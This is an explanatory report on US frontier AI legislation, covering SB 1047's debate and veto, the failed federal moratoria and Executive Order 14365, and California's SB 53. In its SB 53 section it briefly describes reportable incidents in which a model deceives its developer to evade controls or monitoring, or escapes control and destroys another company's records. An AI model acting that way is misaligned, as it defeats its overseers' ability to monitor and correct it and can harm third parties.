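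Meta argued that holding developers responsible for what others did with their published models would discourage them from publishing models at all. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, and the developer cannot withdraw them. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the threshold for a new model. The Assembly privacy committee's figures suggested that far less fine-tuning could change a model's behavior. OpenAI had indicated that changes begin after roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, while leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of modifications.

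The August amendments did not settle this problem. Wiener added the $10 million figure so that people who made small modifications would not become responsible for the whole model. But the final text also used that figure to define which modified copies the original developer was responsible for. Read literally, the definition excluded any copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million. That was probably a drafting slip, since other clauses required developers to test for the risks of later modification, but a court would have had to resolve it.

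Google also wrote to raise concerns. It is a corporate backer of Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed SB 1047 and told the privacy committee that the bill would entrench the largest companies by discouraging new models. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that the state should regulate risky uses of AI, not the technology itself. The registered opponents included the California Land Title Association, whose members were unlikely ever to train a frontier model, which suggests that much of the opposition was general business opposition to new liability. The registered supporters included the state council of the service employees' union, small AI companies and safety groups. Three advocacy organizations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

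Investors campaigned harder than most developers. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI, hired lobbyists and urged founders to write to legislators. Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups, organized a letter of opposition from more than a hundred founders, who feared that developers could go to jail over harm they had failed to foresee. Wiener replied that the perjury clause applied only to someone who knowingly lied to the state, and then removed the clause. Almost none of the founders would have had duties under the bill because of its $100 million minimum. Their argument about indirect effects was stronger, because many of them built products on free models that Meta might stop publishing.

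Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a model large enough to fall under the bill, said on August 26 that California should probably pass it. He said it was a tough call and compared AI to other products that governments regulate because they put the public at risk. Musk was also in a legal and personal dispute with OpenAI, but the bill would have applied to both companies in the same way.

Eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The eight, all Democrats and including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on August 15 and asked him to veto the bill if it passed. They argued that it relied on testing standards that federal scientists had not finished, focused on extreme dangers while neglecting present ones such as disinformation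 and discrimination, and would hurt open-source development. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. The complaint about unfinished standards was partly fair, since the bill told developers to consider guidance that federal scientists were still writing. It was weaker after August, when the duty was reasonable care, which courts routinely judge without an official technical standard.

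### Scientists and the public

The two most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported the bill. In an August letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. In a statement accompanying *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Hinton said that AI needed "legislation with real teeth" and that California was a natural place to start. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign the bill, some of them against their employers' position.

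Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image database helped start the modern AI boom, opposed SB 1047 in an article in *Fortune*. She wrote that it would punish developers for other people's misuse, burden open-source work with a kill switch and deprive academic researchers of models to study. The Assembly committee had by then narrowed the shutdown duty, so the kill switch was no longer a good objection, but Meta had raised the same concern about academic access as a developer. Li had also founded a startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning research group, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill too. Ng argued that a general technology is safe or unsafe only in its applications, and gave the example of an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb.

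A disagreement about evidence lay behind this. LeCun thought it was premature to talk of catastrophe because existing systems were nowhere near capable of causing one. Hinton and Bengio thought capabilities might arrive faster than a legislature could respond. The privacy committee conceded that GPT-4 was unlikely to cause a critical harm and that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless, but it supported the bill because of uncertainty about the next models.

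Opinion polls that described the bill differently found very different levels of support. In late August the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". Seventy per cent supported the bill and 13 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce told its respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they failed to carry out the orders of state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. In that poll 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

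The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because a small startup could hardly spend $100 million on a single training run and the August amendments had removed the new division. The institute's wording was closer to the text but mentioned no possible drawbacks. Economic Security Project, whose California affiliate sponsored the bill, commissioned a YouGov poll that found 78 per cent support among registered voters nationwide. Few voters can have known the bill's details, and a 42-point gap between two polls suggests that many were reacting to how the question described it. Support was broad when the question was about safety testing, but probably not firm enough for a veto to hurt the governor politically, although Wiener's office described it as overwhelming.

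### The votes

The Senate first approved the bill on May 21, by 32 votes to 1. Republicans mostly avoided taking a position in committee. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records a 5–0 committee vote on May 16 in which neither Republican member voted. Open States also records that the bill passed the Assembly privacy committee 8–0 on June 18, with three Republicans not voting.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The 48 supporters listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* include at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis. The amendments made the bill milder on the points the industry cared about most and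 may have kept some supporters from defecting, but opposition in the Senate still grew from one vote to nine.

### Newsom's reasons, and how well they hold up

On September 17, Newsom hinted that he might veto the bill. He said at a conference held by the software company Salesforce that he worried it could have a chilling effect on open-source AI. He had until the end of the month to decide.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mainly objects to the bill's use of cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. Newsom wrote that a rule for only the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models could be equally dangerous or more so. His argument gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that SB 1047 would not have covered but that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model.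 DeepSeek had built R1 on a base model whose final training run, by the company's account, cost less than $6 million in computing power.

Newsom's objection that the bill covered only large models was a weak reason to veto it. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered as well. State regulators could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum. Wiener's first draft had also covered cheaper models of equal capability, and he narrowed it because the industry objected, so Newsom was faulting the bill for a concession to industry. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

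Newsom also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not people used it in a risky setting or with sensitive data. Ng and the Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument. It suits harms such as biased hiring, where the danger comes from the decision a company hands over to the software, but it suits pathogens and cyberattacks much less well. A model that drafts emails for one customer can help another build a weapon, and the developer cannot tell from the setting which it will do. The bill's duties also applied once per model, so a developer would not have had to repeat the tests for each basic function.

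Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to assess. He wanted rules that rested on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement was no substitute for data, and in 2024 nobody could show that a model above the threshold could cause a critical harm, since no such model was on the market. But the bill required developers to test their models as they built them, which was the best way to find out. It also required developers to consider the institute's guidance and California's regulators to keep their rules consistent with it. In the same message, Newsom wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. It is hard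 to insist on evidence first and also refuse to wait for a catastrophe, unless one expects good evidence to arrive between the first warning signs and the disaster.

Newsom also wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The bill provided for this with annual updates to its thresholds and auditing rules, and with a duty of care that would have tightened as good practice improved, though its cost minimum was rigid. The remaining worry, that the bill might curtail innovation, was stronger for models with public weights than for models that companies like OpenAI and Google kept on their own computers and sold access to. The privacy committee pointed out that the required risk assessments resembled what such companies already claimed to do. In ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener similarly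 calls the bill a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made.

Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also accepted that safety protocols were necessary and that penalties for bad actors should be enforceable. Wiener complained that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had offered none of this advice while the bill could still be amended. The second complaint matters for anyone trying to pass such a law, because Wiener had spent the summer negotiating with committees, trade groups and Anthropic without being told what Newsom would need to sign the bill.

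Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the lobbying influenced the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of a wealthy industry. Opposition from Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress also made a veto easier for Newsom, a fellow Democrat, because he could not be accused of siding only with companies. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, on narrower dangers such as deepfakes, so he was willing to regulate AI companies when the rules were less demanding. On the day of the veto, he announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise on new safeguards.

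An override would have taken 27 of 40 votes in the Senate, where the bill had received 30. In the Assembly it would have taken 54 of 80, six more than the bill had received. Sixteen Assembly members had not voted. The legislature had finished its regular business for the year and never held an override vote.

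## Federal attempts to stop state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

State legislators kept writing frontier AI bills after Newsom's veto. New York's legislature passed one, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Wiener was working on a successor to SB 1047. By then Republicans in Congress were trying to make such state laws unenforceable without replacing them with federal rules.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

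In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the budget bill that carried most of President Trump's domestic agenda. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The main exceptions were laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. According to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 state bills. Few of them concerned frontier models.

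The budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass one through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill must change federal spending or revenue by more than an incidental amount, which a plain ban on enforcing state laws does not do. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban in June as a condition on federal broadband money. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service.

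The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on whether provisions satisfy the reconciliation rules. She first let Cruz's condition stand, but a few days later she reportedly asked him to limit it to the $500 million that the bill would add to the program. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the final drafts as putting broadband funding at risk only in states that chose to accept some of the $500 million. States could therefore avoid the ban by declining the money. An even split among the 56 states and territories in the program would have given each about $9 million, and California was unlikely to give up its AI laws for that amount.

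Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, still objected. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Such laws were exempt only if they did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI, and critics thought this condition would disqualify most of the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. The agreement lasted about a day, and by the end of June 30 Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1 by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

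The vote margin overstates the support for state regulation. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Cruz himself voted to strike it. A day earlier, a five-year version had looked as if it might pass.

### Why the opposition crossed party lines

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors opposed it because they did not want the federal government to cancel laws that their own states had passed.

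Republican senators objected to the moratorium for several reasons. Axios (2025) reports that some thought their states had valuable AI rules, and that some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Others raised concerns about deepfake videos, lost jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Democrats gave overlapping reasons. Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Edward Markey, another Democratic sponsor, told CNN (2025) that Congress would not sell out children and local communities to enrich "Big Tech billionaires".

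These reasons all concerned harms that voters could already see. A senator could oppose the moratorium without taking a view on whether a frontier model might help someone build a weapon. No state yet had a frontier AI law in force to defend. The ban was also broad enough to threaten musicians, parents, consumer advocates and state prosecutors at once, which helped its opponents.

Narrow Republican majorities also helped defeat the moratorium. The Senate passed the budget bill on July 1 by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, so Republican leaders could not risk losing another vote over one clause. They had a similar problem in the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill in May, later said she had not known it contained the moratorium and would not vote for it again.

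### The annual defense bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to another bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so legislators often attach proposals to it that could not pass alone. Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt one federal standard for AI, in the defense bill or separately.

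Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so it required at least seven votes from outside the party. Democrats had little reason to help, because the proposal's sponsors had not settled on any federal safeguards to offer in exchange. Several prominent Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, also opposed preemption, and three dozen state attorneys general wrote to Congress against it. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text omitted it.

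Neither chamber voted on the preemption proposal, so it is hard to tell how close it came to passing. Negotiators may have dropped it because they lacked the votes, or because they did not want a dispute about AI to delay a bill that authorizes military pay. Within days of their dropping it, Trump acted without Congress.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

In Executive Order 14365, Trump argued that fifty different state regimes make compliance difficult, particularly for startups, and that some state laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models. The order gave federal agencies several ways to pressure the states.

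The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that required models to alter truthful outputs or that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Frontier AI laws are mostly disclosure laws, so the disclosure instruction threatened them more.

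States on the list would lose access to any broadband money left after paying for construction. Bullock puts the leftover money at more than $21 billion nationally, over forty times the sum in the last draft of the moratorium. The order also directed every agency to consider whether it could withhold discretionary grants from these states, or make them promise not to enforce their AI laws while they received the money.

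Two independent regulators also had roles. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when its statute overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, on computing infrastructure and data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The section allowed further exceptions but did not mention catastrophic risk. As Bullock points out, the exceptions limit only the recommendation, so the task force could still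 sue a state over a child-safety law, and Commerce could still withhold money from the state because of it.

A draft of the order, leaked in November, had criticized SB 53, the transparency law Newsom signed in September 2025, and dismissed concern about catastrophic risk as speculative. The signed order named only one state law, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Bullock took the change to mean that a federal attack on SB 53 was still probable but no longer virtually certain.

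### Why the order could not cancel a state law

A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. To stop SB 53, the administration needed an act of Congress, an agency regulation authorized by Congress, or a court ruling that the law was invalid.

The order suggested that courts might find that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not burden it in certain ways even when Congress has done nothing. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, set out this argument in September 2025. The argument relies on a 1970 Supreme Court case about an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. The court said that a state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The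 firm argues that frontier bills such as the RAISE Act would bring few safety benefits, so almost any burden would be excessive.

Bullock thinks the argument would probably fail. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though the law affected farmers in other states. He reads the decision as allowing most state laws unless they deliberately favor local businesses, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not do. Courts also usually let legislatures decide whether a safety law is worth its cost. His reading of the cases is persuasive, but no court has yet applied them to a frontier AI law.

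The order also invited suits over state laws that conflict with existing federal regulations. Few federal AI regulations exist, partly because the administration had revoked Biden's order and its reporting requirements. The FCC could not easily create one, because Congress gave it authority over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock describes as a staunch supporter of preemption, concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed.

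The First Amendment probably threatens frontier laws more than the commerce argument does. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content, because it probably compelled speech. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California could answer that a safety framework is closer to an ordinary factual disclosure about a product, although a framework must also include some of the developer's opinions about the future.

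The threat to withhold grants could have some effect even if its legal basis was weak. States would argue that Congress had set the formula for broadband money and that Commerce could not add conditions about AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island accepted similar arguments against transport grant conditions that required states to help enforce immigration law. But the broadband statute protects Commerce's decisions from most challenges unless they involve corruption, fraud or misconduct. Even a state that won might wait years for its money. This would put more pressure on poorer rural states than on California or New York, which can afford to go without the grants.

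### What the agencies did in the following year

The Justice Department was the only agency to act on time. Its memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created the task force on January 9. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had published neither the list of onerous state laws nor the broadband conditions, and that the FTC had not issued its statement. Commerce had still published neither in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The delay also held up the FCC, whose 90-day period to act starts only when Commerce publishes the list.

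By July the FTC had sought comment on a proposed policy of pursuing companies that distort their AI systems' outputs toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The proposal offers little help to anyone challenging a law like SB 53, because such a law requires a company to publish and follow a safety framework and does not dictate a model's answers.

The broadband money remained on hold for most of the year. In March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency in charge, postponed its guidance on the $21 billion and on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). At a House hearing on June 30 its head promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September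 the agency decided to spend some of the money connecting more homes and businesses, but further guidance was not imminent, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). At the end of that month six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

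No state is publicly known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. The delay still caused problems, because every state was waiting for its share without knowing for sure which laws would disqualify it.

The task force's first known case was against Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's algorithmic discrimination law before it took effect on June 30, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. Proskauer describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary of the complaint, the department alleged that the law compelled discrimination by race and sex and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department did not rely on the commerce argument in the way the order had suggested.

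Colorado backed down before any court decided the question. Its attorney general reportedly agreed to a suspension (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*), and by July the legislature had repealed the disputed provision (Stateline). But Colorado was an unusually easy target because Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, had criticized it and even supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it. The equal protection argument also does not obviously apply to a law about catastrophic risk.

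In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view without making it a party to the case. The filing put the administration on the unpopular side of the deepfake issue, which had helped defeat the moratorium.

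As of early December 2026, the Justice Department is not publicly known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois frontier law, though it still may. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that a larger body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, will absorb the litigation unit. (Trump had told agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence".) The new body must also direct prosecutions of foreign states, criminal gangs and companies that use AI for fraud, so suing US states will no longer be its members' only job.

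### Blocking a ban compared with passing a law

The moratorium's defeats in 2025 left states able to enforce binding frontier AI laws, which the House version would have barred until 2035. But the defeats put no new duty on any developer. California already had the power to regulate frontier AI in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. Opponents of preemption had to stop it only once, and they had several chances, including in a closely divided House and under the Senate's 60-vote rule. Opponents of SB 1047 had the same advantage in California, where the governor's veto was enough to stop the bill. The failure of two federal bans on state AI laws is therefore stronger evidence that Congress struggles to pass any contested AI measure than that it favors regulation. This gridlock helps state laws last and makes a federal statute harder to pass.

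The coalition that won in July 2025 might not defend frontier laws on their own. Blackburn was briefly willing to accept a five-year moratorium that exempted laws protecting children and artists' voices but would have suspended nearly all other state AI laws. Section 8 of the December order offers a similar compromise by exempting the child-safety laws that have the most support in both parties. A narrower ban would give many of the 99 senators less reason to object, and frontier safety campaigners would have to win votes on the merits of their own bills.

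The order's effect on other states is harder to measure. It did not deter New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act later in December, or Illinois, which enacted its law in 2026. Both are large Democratic states with political reasons to defy Trump. A legislator in a poor rural state who dropped an AI bill to avoid losing broadband money might leave no public record of the reason, so counting the laws that passed does not reveal how many the threat prevented.

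Some defenders of state laws also want federal ones. When Cantwell celebrated the 99–1 vote, she said it would allow work on a new national framework. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately establish comprehensive regulation of AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Such defenders might accept preemption if Congress offered strong enough rules in return. Neither the moratorium nor the December order offered such rules, and the preemption bills of 2026 would have to do so to win their support.

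## California's SB 53, the first frontier AI statute

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and the same day he appointed a group of experts to help provide it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report in June 2025, and Scott Wiener used it to support a second frontier AI bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

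### What the experts advised

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on developers' knowledge of their own models and outsiders should be able to check developers' claims.

In 2024, the major AI developers disclosed little that outsiders could check. They scored an average of 31 per cent on an index of public disclosure for explaining how they reduce risks, and 15 per cent for reporting the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues also described how tobacco and oil companies had kept their own evidence of harm from the public, but did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

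They argued that disclosure would often not be enough, because a developer can disclose only what it knows and no developer fully understands its models. They therefore wanted independent evaluators, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff and have no commercial ties to it. They also wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents, like those that already exist for medicines and transport. Finally, they noticed a gap in whistleblower protections. Many of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

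Newsom had demanded an empirical basis for regulation. Bommasani and colleagues answered that simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons are evidence too, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. They also had more test results to cite than anyone had in 2024. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The industry could hardly dismiss these findings as speculation by outsiders, because they came from the companies themselves.

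### What the statute requires

SB 53 uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold, and the law covers a company as soon as it starts to train such a model. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliates. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

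A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

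When any frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may put all this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

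Some dangers arise before release, when a company uses a new model for its own research. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster response agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot compare them with what the company says elsewhere.

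All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
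- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, which means that the disaster the law is about has happened.
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Deception by a model is the only type of incident that is reportable before anyone is harmed. Members of the public may also report incidents. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

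The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary by a supporter, objected that companies would find it safest to stop talking about catastrophic risk. The required reports prevent companies from being completely silent, but executives can still avoid the subject in interviews.

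GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute as signed, including its penalty and whistleblower clauses. A frontier developer may not silence or punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

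Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of one is now reporting a violation of law. This partly closes the gap that Newsom's experts had noticed.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and tell the truth, but the statute provides no fine if it doesn't.

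Enforcement also needs money. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out the law, and said it could not do so without new funding. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final text assigns to the Office of Emergency Services.

The act took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer.

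### What the legislature removed by September 5

The bill was considerably stronger in July. For a hearing on July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments that Wiener accepted, including annual independent audits from 2030. The committee also added a fifth kind of reportable incident, in which a model first reached one of the danger thresholds in the developer's own safety protocol. The state would then have learned of a dangerous capability before anyone used it to cause harm.

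The final amendments, dated September 5, left out both additions. In its analysis for a September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 ways the bill had become narrower since July and said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

The changes to the incident definitions matter most for early warning. Under the July text, a developer that discovered the theft of a frontier model's weights, for example by a foreign intelligence service, would have had 15 days to tell the state. The statute requires no such report until the theft leads to a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which might happen months later through a copy that the developer cannot see.

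The definition of loss of control narrowed similarly, because property damage no longer counts. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys another company's records, the developer need not report it unless someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The July wording was arguably too broad, since "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong file, but legislators could have excluded trivial breaches without requiring an injury.

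The whistleblower chapter has its own list of incidents, which still includes a theft of weights that causes property damage. This list helps determine which employees have special protection, but it does not create a duty to report.

The legislature also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers. The July bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the statute the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change it. The July bill would also have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use and explain why they had decided to release a model.

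One change made the bill stricter. The July text required companies to write, implement and publish their protocols, and the final version added "comply with". Without those words, a company might have argued that it had implemented its protocols despite a single lapse.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

The table compares the final texts of the two bills.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
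|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies above $500 million in revenue |
| Before training | Secure the model and be able to shut it down | No such duty, though the framework must describe security for weights |
| Safety document | Protocol specific enough for an outsider to check | Framework on ten subjects, with a duty to comply |
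| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, which a court could judge | None beyond the company's own framework |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Internal use | Same ban, with exceptions such as testing | Confidential risk summaries to the state |
| Audits | Independent and yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; three of four kinds require harm |
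| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Special protection only for employees who deal with incident risk |
| Computing clusters | Operators had to identify large customers and be able to shut down their work | No duties |
| Court orders | Attorney general could seek one before harm occurred | No express power to seek one against a developer's safety practices |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent; only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |

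SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on almost every point, but under SB 53 a company could be fined up to $1 million just for failing to publish its safety document, a failure for which SB 1047 provided no fine.

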